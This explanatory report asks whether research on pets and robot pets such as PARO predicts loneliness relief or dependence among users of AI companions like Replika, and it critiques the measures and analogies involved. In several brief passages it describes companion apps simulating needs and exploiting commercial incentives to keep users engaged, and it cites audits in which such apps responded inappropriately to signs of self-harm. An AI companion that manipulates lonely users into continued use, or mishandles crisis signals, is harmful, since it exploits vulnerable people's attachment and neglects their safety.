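# What Studies of Pets and Robot Pets Predict About Dependence on AI Companions

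## Pets, robot pets and AI companions, and what dependence means

People have long kept animals for company as well as for work. Manufacturers began selling robot animals around 2000, and since the late 2010s millions of people have started using software that talks with them as a friend, confidant or partner. Psychologists have published studies of the bond between owners and pets since at least 1983. Some researchers now use those studies, and a smaller set about robot animals, to predict how conversational AI will affect people who talk to it every day. Some predict that it will provide company for people who have too little, while others predict that users will withdraw from other people and be unable to stop using it. Whether the animal research supports either prediction depends on what the researchers measured and how they used certain words, especially "attachment" and "dependence",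 which mean different things to different groups.

### Three kinds of companion

The most familiar companion is a pet such as a dog. About 69% of Australian households own a pet and 48% own a dog, according to *The Relationship Between Attachment to Pets and Mental Health and Wellbeing* (Northrope, Shnookal and colleagues, 2025). Owners feed, walk and play with their dogs, and very often talk to them. A dog understands few of the words, responds with its body, and needs care even when its owner doesn't feel like giving it.

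A robot pet is a machine in animal form that reacts to touch or sound but holds no conversation. The most studied is PARO, which the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata modelled on a baby harp seal. It has sensors under its white fur, and when someone strokes it or speaks to it, it squeals and moves its head and flippers. Its users typically live in care homes, and many have dementia. A staff member sets the seal on a resident's lap, the resident pets it and perhaps talks to it for a while, and then the staff member takes it away.

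Replika is a conversational app sold as a companion. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports that it launched in 2017 and had over 30 million users by August 2024. The user names a character, designs its appearance, chooses whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and then types or speaks to it. The software keeps details from earlier conversations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes interviews with 14 users who talked to it daily, for anything from minutes to hours. Some left the app open while they worked, and others saved it for lunch or bedtime. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an assistant, but Manoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which about a fifth of its users also treated it as a social and emotional companion. "AI companion" is therefore best defined by use, as any conversational AI system with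 which someone keeps up a personal relationship, however it is sold.

### Loneliness, comfort and relief

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want, so someone with forty colleagues can still be lonely. Because it is a feeling, researchers have to ask people about it, and most use the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the version on the UCLA pages of Letitia Anne Peplau, who co-wrote the scale, people rate how often they have felt what each statement describes, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). One statement is "There is no one I can turn to." For statements that describe feeling connected, such as "I feel in tune with the people around me", researchers reverse the scores before adding everything up.

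The standard form has 20 statements and a total between 20 and 80. A short form has three questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Researchers score the short form differently. Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring loneliness*, used a range of 3 to 9, while the Japanese survey *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* used 3 to 12. There is also no agreed cut-off score for loneliness. Gosling and colleagues gave both forms to 1,742 French midwifery students and found that the share who counted as lonely varied widely with the cut-off. A difference in average score between two groups is usually safer to interpret than a reported percentage of people who are lonely.

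The scale measures how often a person feels lonely, which changes slowly. Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, reported a correlation of .73 between people's scores a year apart. How lonely someone feels at a given moment is a different quantity. Suppose a Replika user rates her loneliness at 70 out of 100, talks to the app for twenty minutes, and then rates it at 55. The drop is momentary comfort. Lasting relief would mean that weeks or months later she is less lonely than she would have been without the app. The app can comfort her every night without bringing lasting relief, much as aspirin can stop each headache without making headaches rarer. De Freitas interprets one week-long experiment in roughly this way, with loneliness falling at each session but no build-up of the effect across sessions.

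Lasting relief is much harder to show because it requires a comparison group. People tend to join a study when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better anyway. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had no group that went without a chatbot in their four-week ChatGPT experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes they saw in loneliness.

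### Attachment

Attachment theory began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who studied infants and their caregivers. De Freitas describes the four markers researchers use to recognise an attachment. Proximity maintenance is the effort to stay close, and separation distress is the upset when the other is gone. A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort in trouble, and a secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to explore. A toddler in a playground shows all four when she keeps her father in sight, cries if he leaves, runs to him when she falls, and climbs higher because he is there.

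Attachment theory does not require the other party to feel anything in return, so psychologists have applied it to celebrities, objects, pets and now software. The secure base is the hardest marker to establish in these cases. A user who opens Replika at every spare moment, misses it during an outage and turns to it after a quarrel has shown closeness, distress and comfort. These behaviors do not show whether the app also makes the user bolder with other people, and De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative.

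Attachments vary in style as well as strength. Northrope and colleagues describe two dimensions of insecurity: anxiety, in which a person craves closeness and worries that the other will not be available, and avoidance, in which a person keeps a distance. Someone low on both is secure. A person can be strongly attached and fully secure, and none of the four markers implies harm.

### Dependence

Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that continues although it harms some part of their life, such as sleep, work or time with other people. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) define problematic AI use in nearly the same way, as use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. They trace the idea from the clinical criteria for substance and behavioural disorders, through scales for problematic use of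 games, the internet and smartphones, to chatbots. The clinical criteria include preoccupation, withdrawal, a need for more and more, and loss of control.

Dependence is easy to confuse with attachment, habit, heavy use and substitution. Attachment concerns what the companion means to a person, and most attachments take away nothing that the person would want back. A habit is something people do on cue, without deciding to, and can usually drop after a few awkward days. Heavy use refers only to hours. A translator may use ChatGPT for six hours a day and stop easily when work ends. Suh and colleagues endorse an older warning by the psychologist Daniel Kardefelt-Winther against calling frequent use a problem when the user is in control and functioning well. Substitution means using a companion in place of people. It may be what makes a reliance harmful, but a person can choose it freely and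 reverse it, and a dependent person may lose sleep or a job without losing any friends.

In everyday speech, dependence has another meaning. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four called themselves dependent, yet as a group they did not score as dependent on the existing scales. Participants used the word to mean constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, along with a fear that their abilities were wasting away. That is a real worry, but a student who can no longer write an email unaided has a different problem from someone who cannot end a relationship with a chatbot.

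Three harder cases test the definition.

A widow who talks to her dog every day is almost certainly attached to it, and the talking may also be a habit, but nothing here suggests that it harms her. If she talks to the dog because the person she used to talk to has died, she is not obviously substituting the dog for that person either, since she can no longer talk to them. Her attachment would start to look like dependence if she kept refusing to visit her daughter because she could not bear a night away from the dog, even though she regretted it each time.

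A blind man depends on his guide dog in the ordinary sense of the word, and giving it up would be very hard. But the dog gives him freedom of movement, which makes it a secure base in an almost literal sense. He falls outside the definition of dependence because his reliance doesn't harm him. Questionnaires about affection can't distinguish harmful reliance from helpful reliance. In *Exploring the Relationship between Persons with Hearing Loss/Deafness and Their Hearing Dogs*, owners of hearing dogs averaged 81.2 on a 23-item pet attachment scale with a maximum of 92. We would expect people whose dogs help them all day to score that high, and the score doesn't show whether their reliance is harmful.

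A student who cannot sleep without talking to a chatbot may or may not be dependent on it. If she chats for ten minutes and sleeps well, and on a camping trip without signal sleeps badly for two nights and then normally, she has a bedtime habit, perhaps with some attachment. If she means to stop at midnight but is still typing at two, misses lectures and has tried several times to cut down, she is dependent. The difference shows up only over time and when something interrupts the routine, so a single survey will often miss it.

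### What the questionnaires measure

The most common measure of attachment to pets is the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale. Lund, Corr and colleagues (2025), in *The development of a brief version of the Lexington Attachment to Pets*, found it in 175 papers from 1992 to early 2024. Its items fall into three groups: general attachment, "people substitution", and animal rights and welfare. Agreeing with a "people substitution" item doesn't necessarily mean that a pet has replaced human company. *The Brief Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale* gives the example "I love my pet because it never judges me", which an owner who sees friends every evening could agree with.

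The Pet Attachment Questionnaire, by Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, is closer to attachment theory because it separates anxiety from avoidance. *How Attachment to Dogs and to Other Humans Relate to Mental Health* quotes an anxiety item about feeling frustrated when the pet seems unavailable, and an avoidance item about preferring not to be too close. *Exploring the connection between pet attachment and owner mental health* describes a similar 16-item measure that includes the avoidance item "I prefer not to depend on my pet." Agreeing with it raises a person's insecurity score. Research in this tradition therefore treats willingness to depend on a pet as part of a healthy bond, which is nearly the opposite of what dependence means in research on chatbots.

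The instruments for AI are newer and more clinical. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from OpenAI's own research, and a study by Fang and colleagues each measured emotional dependence and problematic use. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) built an inventory of the human-AI bond from interviews with 52 Chinese users, then tested it on 673 more. Its four parts are emotional realism (the sense that the relationship is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. They intend the inventory to be neutral, so a high score means a strong bond, whether good or bad.

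| Questionnaire | Length and scoring | What a high score indicates | Covers loss of control or cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale | 23 items, total 0–69 | Strong bond with a pet | No |
| Pet Attachment Questionnaire | 26 items rated 1–7, separate scores for anxiety and avoidance | Insecure bond with a pet | No |
| Emotional dependence, as in Fang and colleagues | Average from 1 to 5 | Distress when apart from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it | In part |
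| Problematic use, as in Suh and colleagues | 10 items, average from 1 to 5 | Use that crowds out sleep, tasks and interests | Yes, cost better than control |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | 20 items rated 1–5 | Strong bond with an AI | No |

Even the two AI scales meant to measure dependence do not fully match the definition. Distress at separation counts towards emotional dependence, though it is also an ordinary sign of attachment. Suh and colleagues' scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is how anyone uses a safe haven. They also dropped the original item closest to the core of dependence, trying and failing to cut down, because another scale in their survey covered it. A moderately raised score on either scale may therefore come from a person who is fond of a chatbot and has not been harmed by it.

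Few studies of pets or robot pets measured dependence. Lund and colleagues list nine instruments for adults' attachment to animals of more than one species, and none has dependence in its name or subscales. Trials of robot pets have mostly recorded mood, agitation, loneliness and quality of life. In a care home where staff decide when and for how long a robot seal is available, a resident has little chance to use it too much. Any forecast about dependence on AI based on this work must therefore assume how attachment or comfort relates to dependence.

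### How to read a trial

Most of this report's discussion of benefits relies on randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives what. For example, a computer might randomly assign 100 of 200 lonely volunteers to a companion app and the other 100 to a daily journal, which is the control condition. The two groups should differ at the start only by luck, so if they differ at the end by more than luck would produce, the app is probably the cause.

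After eight weeks, the app group averages 41 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and the journal group averages 43. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of scores, is 10 points within each group. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or (41 − 43) / 10 = −0.2. The minus sign means the app group is less lonely. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 app users are less lonely than the average journal-keeper, compared with 50 if the app had no effect.

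With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.08. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the app may do nothing, but it also includes a benefit of nearly medium size, so it would be wrong to conclude that the app has no effect. With 400 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to roughly −0.34 to −0.06.

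Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of topic, so they can compare those conditions fairly. But participants chose how long to use it. Everyone was asked for at least five minutes a day, but daily averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. Any link between longer use and loneliness in the trial is therefore only a correlation, since lonelier people may talk for longer.

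When researchers pool several trials, they can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect across settings. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (2026), a meta-analysis from Palacký University Olomouc, combined seven randomised trials, with 580 participants in total, of interventions ranging from apps to social robots. The average effect was −0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.17 and a much wider prediction interval from −1.14 to 0.63. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, an intervention in a new setting could leave people anywhere from 11 points less lonely than the control group to 6 points lonelier. Seven trials are too few to estimate this range precisely, and the calculation assumes that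 the new setting resembles the old ones.

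## When a finding about one companion can be carried over to another

A prediction interval covers new settings for the same sort of intervention. Predicting Replika's effects on its users from studies of dogs or robot seals is a bigger jump, because the companion changes as well as the setting. People usually make this jump with an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other has that feature too, or something like it.

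Arguments by analogy range from excellent to hopeless. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. Counting similarities doesn't separate good analogies from bad ones. Sameness of colour among swans has the same logical properties as congruence among line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because white swans do. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature we want to predict, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

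### The argument, premise by premise

For companions, the argument runs like this:

1. Pets or robot pets have effect X.
2. X comes about through cause M.
3. AI companions share M.
4. Nothing else in AI companions cancels the effect of M.
5. So AI companions have X.

Let X be lower loneliness, and let M be having someone at home who always responds to you.

Getting a dog may not make people less lonely. People who get dogs differ from people who don't, and a small study can find a difference by chance. Researchers can test this without knowing anything about AI, by running randomised trials and pooling the results. If the trials find no benefit from dogs, chatbots might still reduce loneliness in some other way, but the dog studies would no longer be a reason to think so.

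Even when an effect is real, its cause may be unclear. A dog responds to its owner, gets her out of the house and gives her something to look after, and any of these could be what helps. Howick and Aronson, who write on evidence-based medicine, warn that our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete and may not hold outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. They still think that knowing the mechanism can reduce the problem of carrying results over, though nothing removes it. Some good analogies have also been made without a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He had no causal explanation linking the twelve properties to this one, but he treated the guess as a reason to run the experiment. That is about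 as much as an analogy without a known cause can support.

The premise that AI companions share the cause faces a subtler difficulty, which philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To know that the same cause lowers loneliness in chatbot users, we would have to study chatbot users, and by then we would know whether chatbots lower loneliness without needing the dog studies. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's proposal for avoiding this circle, which is to compare the two cases only at a late stage that any effect has to pass through. If dogs make owners less lonely by getting them into conversation with neighbours, we need only check whether chatbot users have more such conversations, and can ignore the earlier stages.

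Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Animal evidence helped because people had already been exposed and developed the disease, and the open question was whether the exposure had caused it. Khosrowi thinks the method is much less useful for forecasts, at least with the statistical data that policy researchers prefer. AI companions raise both kinds of question. Some heavy users are lonely now, and we can ask whether the app contributed, but we can only forecast what thirty years of nightly use would do.

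Nobody can fully establish the remaining premise, that nothing cancels the effect, because the list of things that might interfere has no end. In Khosrowi's example, extra tuition helps pupils in one place because they go over the lesson again, but harms them in another because classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Something similar could happen with AI companions. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users faced disapproval when others found out about the relationship, and often hesitated to mention it, whereas few people hide owning a dog. According to the philosopher Reiss (2017), we needn't examine every difference, only those that concern a feature responsible for the causal relation. A chatbot's lack of a body, for example, matters a great deal if touch is what calms people.

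Better data of the same kind won't fix another limit. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, use trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. The countries differ in nine ways that might matter, but six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, so very different forecasts for Bosnia can fit the same evidence perfectly. Enrolling more borrowers in each country would make each result more precise but add no comparisons.

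Their smallest numerical example can be adapted to companions. Suppose a dog lowers loneliness by 1.2 points compared with no companion because it can be touched and it responds, and that these two effects add up. A text chatbot only responds. If touch lowers loneliness by 0.2 points, responding lowers it by 1.0. If touch lowers it by 1.5, responding raises it by 0.3, and the chatbot makes people lonelier. Studying more dogs would not tell us which is true. If we assume that neither feature can shift loneliness by more than 1 point in either direction, the chatbot must lower it by between 0.2 and 1.0 points, which is still a wide range. Testing a plush toy, which can be touched but doesn't respond, would tell us far more. If the toy lowered loneliness by 0.7 points, responding would lower it by 0.5, provided the two effects do add up.

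### Four questions to ask of any finding

The premises turn into four questions that someone can put to a particular study.

1. Is the finding real?
2. Does the AI companion share its cause?
3. Is the outcome the same?
4. Are the users, and the amount of contact, similar?

An earlier version of this list appears in a 1963 passage by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, quoted in *External Validity* (2015). They described generalising as a question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements a finding extends to. In studies of companions, the treatment is the companion and the time spent with it, and the measurement is whatever the researchers counted as loneliness, comfort or attachment.

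Asking which outcome a study measured guards against switching to a different outcome partway through the argument. "Pets comfort people, so chatbots will relieve loneliness" moves from momentary comfort to lasting relief. A finding about one outcome may not hold for another, even when the companion stays the same. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 American and British adults who talked to AI for social purposes into five groups, according to how they related to it. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in how close and cared for the AI made them feel, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The survey can't show what caused what, but it suggests that a finding about feeling cared for is a poor guide to loneliness in the same users. It should be an even poorer guide when the companion changes too.

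The question about users and contact covers the most common reasons an effect shrinks or reverses. Twenty minutes with a companion may help a person who would be harmed by five hours, and companionship that helps someone with no visitors can take up time that another person would have spent with friends. Features of the companion that might cancel the effect, such as being run by a business with an interest in keeping people talking, belong under the question about cause.

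### De Freitas's table

De Freitas makes the most explicit comparison of AI companions with other things people get attached to. He rates five kinds of attachment target on seven features that he thinks strengthen attachment or the urge to give care. A tick below means he considers the feature at least partly characteristic of that kind.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
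|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal: responds to what the person does | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Empathetic: appears to understand feelings | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Sentient: seems to have an inner life | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Validating: tends to affirm feelings | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Non-judgmental | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Elicits caregiving | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Only AI companions have all seven. De Freitas concludes that they are "hyper attachment objects", meaning that people become unusually attached to them, and says that an app can also simulate needs of its own so that users want to care for it. His best evidence comes from surveys of active Replika users, who rated their AI as closer to them than anyone in their lives except close family. When asked to imagine losing it, they expected to mourn it more than any other technology but less than a beloved pet.

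The surveys support a narrower claim than the table does. Surveys of active Replika users leave out people who quit, and ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked their assistant below every human relationship. Strong attachment also looks uncommon. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports research by Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in the US and UK had some experience using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt a bond with one, the highest rate of any age group. Replika users' expected grief also fits the theory poorly, because they expected to grieve more for a pet than for the AI, even though the table gives pets five ticks and the AI seven.

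Some ticks in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because De Freitas defines "sentient" and "empathetic" by how the companion seems to the person. The same tick therefore records a fact about celebrities but only an impression of chatbots. That impression may be weak. In the earlier survey that Sahandi and Banks reanalysed, users rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that their AI could feel things such as pleasure, fear and joy. The average was 2.78, and even the most bonded group, about one user in fifteen, averaged 3.94, just under the midpoint. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 heavy users, who were often deeply attached to the chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities. If people bond with chatbots without believing they have an inner life, the "sentient" row explains less than its place in the table implies.

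Apparent empathy may be enough to comfort someone, since De Freitas, in his own experiments, traced the comfort to feeling heard. But someone who needs the companion to recognise an emergency needs more, and De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to signs of depression or self-harm.

Four rows are missing that could change a forecast:

- **Touch.** Pets and people can be held, and so can a teddy bear. A text chatbot can't.
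- **Mortality.** Most dogs die before their owners do. A chatbot doesn't age, though the company that runs it can alter it or close it down.
- **Cost.** A dog has to be fed and walked whatever mood its owner is in, and the walking may be part of the benefit.
- **Commercial incentive.** No one profits when a dog's owner stays on the sofa with it for another hour. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and make a commodity of intimacy. De Freitas discusses the same incentive in his text but gives it no row.

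Even with a complete table, we couldn't make a forecast by adding up ticks, because the arithmetic problem from the loan trials applies here too. Suppose we knew exactly how much objects, celebrities, pets and humans each reduce loneliness. Four kinds of companion allow only three independent comparisons, which is too few to separate the effects of seven features. For example, pets and humans both respond and both elicit care, so we couldn't tell from the table how much each of those features contributes. The effect of a companion with all seven features would remain undetermined.

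### Animals, friends or celebrities

Pets and humans each have five ticks, all shared with AI companions, so the table doesn't show which is the better comparison, and researchers disagree.

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, argues for comparing robots with animals in her 2021 book *The New Breed*. She tells Kozlov in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots* that comparing robots with people leads to the assumption that robots will replace people. Animals also sense, decide and learn on their own, and we have lived with them for a very long time without expecting them to replace us. If her uncle got a dog, she says, she wouldn't worry that it would replace his human relationships. Gail Melson, Peter Kahn, Alan Beck and Batya Friedman found some experimental support for the comparison in a study of Sony's robot dog AIBO. Most of the children treated it in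 ways that resembled how they treated a live dog, although they touched the live dog more.

Darling's argument is strongest for machines with bodies. Marinetto's (2021) review of *The New Breed* notes that the book is largely about physical robots, because embodiment has particular effects, and that Darling doesn't claim robots and animals are the same. Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling* reports that part of her case was that a robot disappoints anyone who expects it to behave like a human. That was a fair description of a robot vacuum cleaner, but it doesn't fit software that can discuss a divorce at length. Darling has since written, in a *Wired* essay that MIT News excerpts, that machines have suddenly become very skilled at language. The example of the uncle's dog is reassuring partly because the dog can't do what his friends do, so it is less reassuring about software that can hold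 a conversation.

Language is the main reason to prefer human friendship as the comparison. People tell chatbots about their day, ask for advice and feel understood. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) cites earlier work in which emotional dependence on chatbots mirrored the problems found in human relationships. But a friend can introduce you to other friends, has needs that compete with yours, and can leave. Where a finding about friendship depends on any of these, applying it to chatbots would mislead us.

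Others start from parasocial ties, the one-sided bonds people form with celebrities and fictional characters. The comparison fits in that nobody on the other side reciprocates, but it fits badly with a companion that answers, remembers last week's conversation and adapts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, review this dispute and conclude that the bond is a distinct form that resembles a relationship but is neither ordinary friendship nor mere use of a tool. In their analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers, knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

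It makes more sense to choose the comparison separately for each effect. Manoli and colleagues found that users valued both humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, and qualities no human has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. The relevant evidence on feeling heard comes from human conversation, while pets are a closer comparison for companionship that never judges or tires. When a company withdraws a character that its audience loves, the end of a television series may be a closer comparison than either.

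### A robot seal and a lonely student

Consider the argument "a robot seal calms people with dementia, so a text chatbot will calm lonely students."

Even if the trials of PARO, the robot seal, show residents becoming calmer, whether that finding carries over to a student using an AI companion depends on what calmed them. The resident has a warm, furry weight in her lap that moves when she strokes it, and usually a staff member beside her who brought it. The student has words on a phone. The two situations have little in common except that something responds. The finding might carry over if responsiveness calms the resident, but not if the fur or the staff member does. A trial comparing the seal with the same seal switched off would help to show which.

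The outcomes differ too. In a care home, "calm" typically means that staff see less agitation, such as pacing or shouting. A lonely student using an AI companion may not be agitated at all, and she would like to change a feeling that only she can report. The users and the amount of contact also differ. A resident may not be sure whether the robot seal is alive, and staff decide how long she has it, whereas the student knows she is talking to an AI and can continue late into the night.

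The argument fails on three of the four questions, but its conclusion may still be true. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion reported better wellbeing than students who weren't. This is direct evidence about students, although the comparison group received nothing, so the benefit may have come from being given something new. Anyone who has this direct evidence no longer needs to extrapolate from the seal, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle.

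The seal does support the weaker conclusion that a machine can change how a person feels without understanding anything. The findings from its trials could also carry over to a similar robot. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, describes Familiar, a furry robot prototype that former iRobot chief Colin Angle unveiled in May 2026. Its personality is meant to develop as its owner's relationship with it deepens. If a care home used Familiar in the same short sessions with the same kind of residents, the PARO trials would be a reasonable first guide to the results.

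### A dog that could talk and never died

A thought experiment helps to locate where the animal evidence runs out. Start with an ordinary dog and change one thing at a time.

Findings about dog walking should still apply to a dog that could understand and use speech, since it would still need walking and neighbours would still stop to talk. Findings about confiding in a dog probably wouldn't, because a dog is a safe listener partly because it can't follow the story. If its owner complained about her sister, a talking dog could ask what the sister actually said, disagree, or take the sister's side.

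If a dog lived forever, its owner would be spared the grief of its death, but she would also lose the point at which the bond ordinarily ends and she has to decide what to do with her evenings. Someone who got the dog at twenty could still be confiding in it at eighty. No study of pets has followed an attachment like that, because none has existed.

The next change is that a company owns the dog, charges a monthly fee and can rewrite its character at any time. Grief becomes possible again without a death, and the dog may start asking her not to go out. The last change removes the body, and with it the fur, the walks and the contact with neighbours. The result is close to Replika. Any forecast drawn from pets fails at whichever of these changes alters or removes the feature it depends on.

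The company Curio sells stuffed animals that talk to children as young as three through a language model, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). Researchers could test the effect of speech on its own by giving half the families a toy with the voice switched off. Both groups of children would be hugging the same kind of stuffed animal, so a difference between them would come from the talking.

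## Whether owning a pet makes people less lonely

Most studies that compare pet owners with people without pets have found little or no difference in loneliness. Arguments that use pets to predict the effects of chatbots often start with the claim that pets make people less lonely, and owners tend to agree. In an online survey of 5,061 dog and cat owners during the pandemic, 66% said that their pet reduced their loneliness. But a survey of owners can't show how lonely they would be without their pets.

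### What the reviews found

Gilbey and Tani's 2015 review of the quantitative research found 290 studies, of which 21 met its criteria, according to McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *There is promising evidence that animal-assisted therapies can alleviate loneliness*. None gave conclusive evidence that companion animals relieve loneliness. The promising results came from animal-assisted therapy, but some other part of the therapy, rather than the animal, may have helped.

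*Pet ownership, loneliness, and social isolation* (Kretzler, König and Hajek, 2022) reviewed 24 observational studies, in which people decided for themselves whether to have a pet. Most of the studies of adults before the pandemic found no reliable link between pets and loneliness. In one large exception, among 5,210 people in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, pet owners had 24% higher odds of being lonely than people without pets.

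The review's abstract reports that studies after the start of the pandemic mostly linked pets to lower loneliness, which is a generous reading of five studies of adults. One of them, the survey in which 66% of owners credited their pets, had no comparison group. Of the other four, a British survey found that owners were less lonely, an Australian survey of people living alone found the same for dog owners but not cat owners, and two found no significant difference.

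The British survey was the largest of the five, with 5,926 respondents. The Conversation's *Pets and the pandemic* reports that pet owners had poorer mental health than other people before the lockdown, but that their mental health and loneliness worsened less during it. *Human-animal relationships and interactions during the Covid-19 lockdown phase in the UK* (Ratschen, Shoesmith and colleagues, 2020) describes a single online questionnaire that ran from April to June 2020. Respondents must therefore have answered the "before" questions from memory, and people who felt their dog was getting them through the lockdown may have remembered the earlier months differently.

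Results for young people are also inconsistent. In a study of 293 students at rural American high schools before the pandemic, pet owners were less lonely than students without pets. A later study of American middle schools found that loneliness rose more among pet owners than among their classmates during the pandemic.

### Large surveys since the reviews

The most precise estimate comes from *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health* (Marti, Hediger and colleagues, 2026), which used a representative 2021 survey of 2,328 adults in Switzerland. Respondents had signed up for a general survey of social attitudes, so animal lovers had no special reason to take part. After adjustment for age, education, employment, household size and other differences, pet owners scored 0.01 points lower than people without pets on a loneliness scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to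 0.09). Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so even the ends of the interval correspond to a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations.

However, the survey may have missed a benefit, because it measured loneliness with one question, about how often the respondent felt isolated from other people. A dog could make its owner feel less alone in the evenings without bringing any people into her life, and she could truthfully give the same answer as before.

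The RAMP study, which followed the mental health of British adults during the pandemic, used the UCLA Loneliness Scale instead. Aarhus University's *Researchers* reports that the team tracked 6,018 people over 12 months and found no general benefit from pets. Owners had slightly more depression and anxiety than people without pets. Dog owners were more likely to exercise daily (40% versus 35%), but their mental health was no better. Dog and cat owners who lived alone were slightly less lonely than other people living alone. Among those who lived with a partner, family or roommates, pets made no measurable difference to loneliness.

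*Pet Ownership, Pet Attachment, and Longitudinal Changes in Psychological Health* (Friedmann, Gee and colleagues, 2025), the study with the longest follow-up, did not measure loneliness. It followed 596 people aged 50 or over in the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging, 178 of them pet owners, for an average of seven and a half years. Anxiety fell and happiness rose among owners, while the opposite happened among non-owners. Depression changed in much the same way in both groups. Owners' scores on a broader mental wellbeing questionnaire, which includes social functioning, fell faster than non-owners' scores. A single effect of pets seems unlikely to explain all of these results.

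### Sixty-five Hungarian households

Questioning the same people before and after they get a pet is a better way to find out what the pet does. Mokos, Kubinyi and colleagues (2025) did this with a Hungarian online panel in *Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being*. The panel's organisers had invited people to a "Coronavirus study" without mentioning pets. A total of 2,783 people answered three times in 2020, around the start of April, in late May and around the end of September. Over that period, 65 of their households gained one pet each: 21 dogs, 28 cats and 16 other animals.

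Average wellbeing changed as the pandemic went on, so the researchers compared each person's score with everyone else's in the same wave. Overall, people whose households gained a pet did no better or worse than people without pets. Cheerfulness rose between people's last answers before the pet arrived and their first answers afterwards, one to four months later. But in other models, which used all three waves, people in households that gained a dog became less active, less calm and less cheerful. The researchers conclude that a new pet gives a short lift, followed by a decline if the pet is a dog. They suggest that the novelty wears off while the work of looking after the pet continues.

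The data can hardly support that sequence. Only four of the 21 dogs had arrived by May, so only four households answered twice after their dog came. The other 17 answered only once after theirs came, in the autumn. For those 17, the early lift and the supposedly later decline both come from the same autumn answers. The models differ mainly in which earlier answers they compare with the autumn ones.

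The results are also fragile. The estimated rise in cheerfulness, about 2.1 standard deviations, is hard to believe for a question with four possible answers, and the small sample or the form of the model may have inflated it. When the researchers re-ran their models on 1,000 random resamplings of the participants, the 95% intervals for most of the declines among dog owners included zero, although the fall in activity held up better. With nine measures and four sets of models about gaining a pet, we would expect one or two significant results by chance, even before counting comparisons between species.

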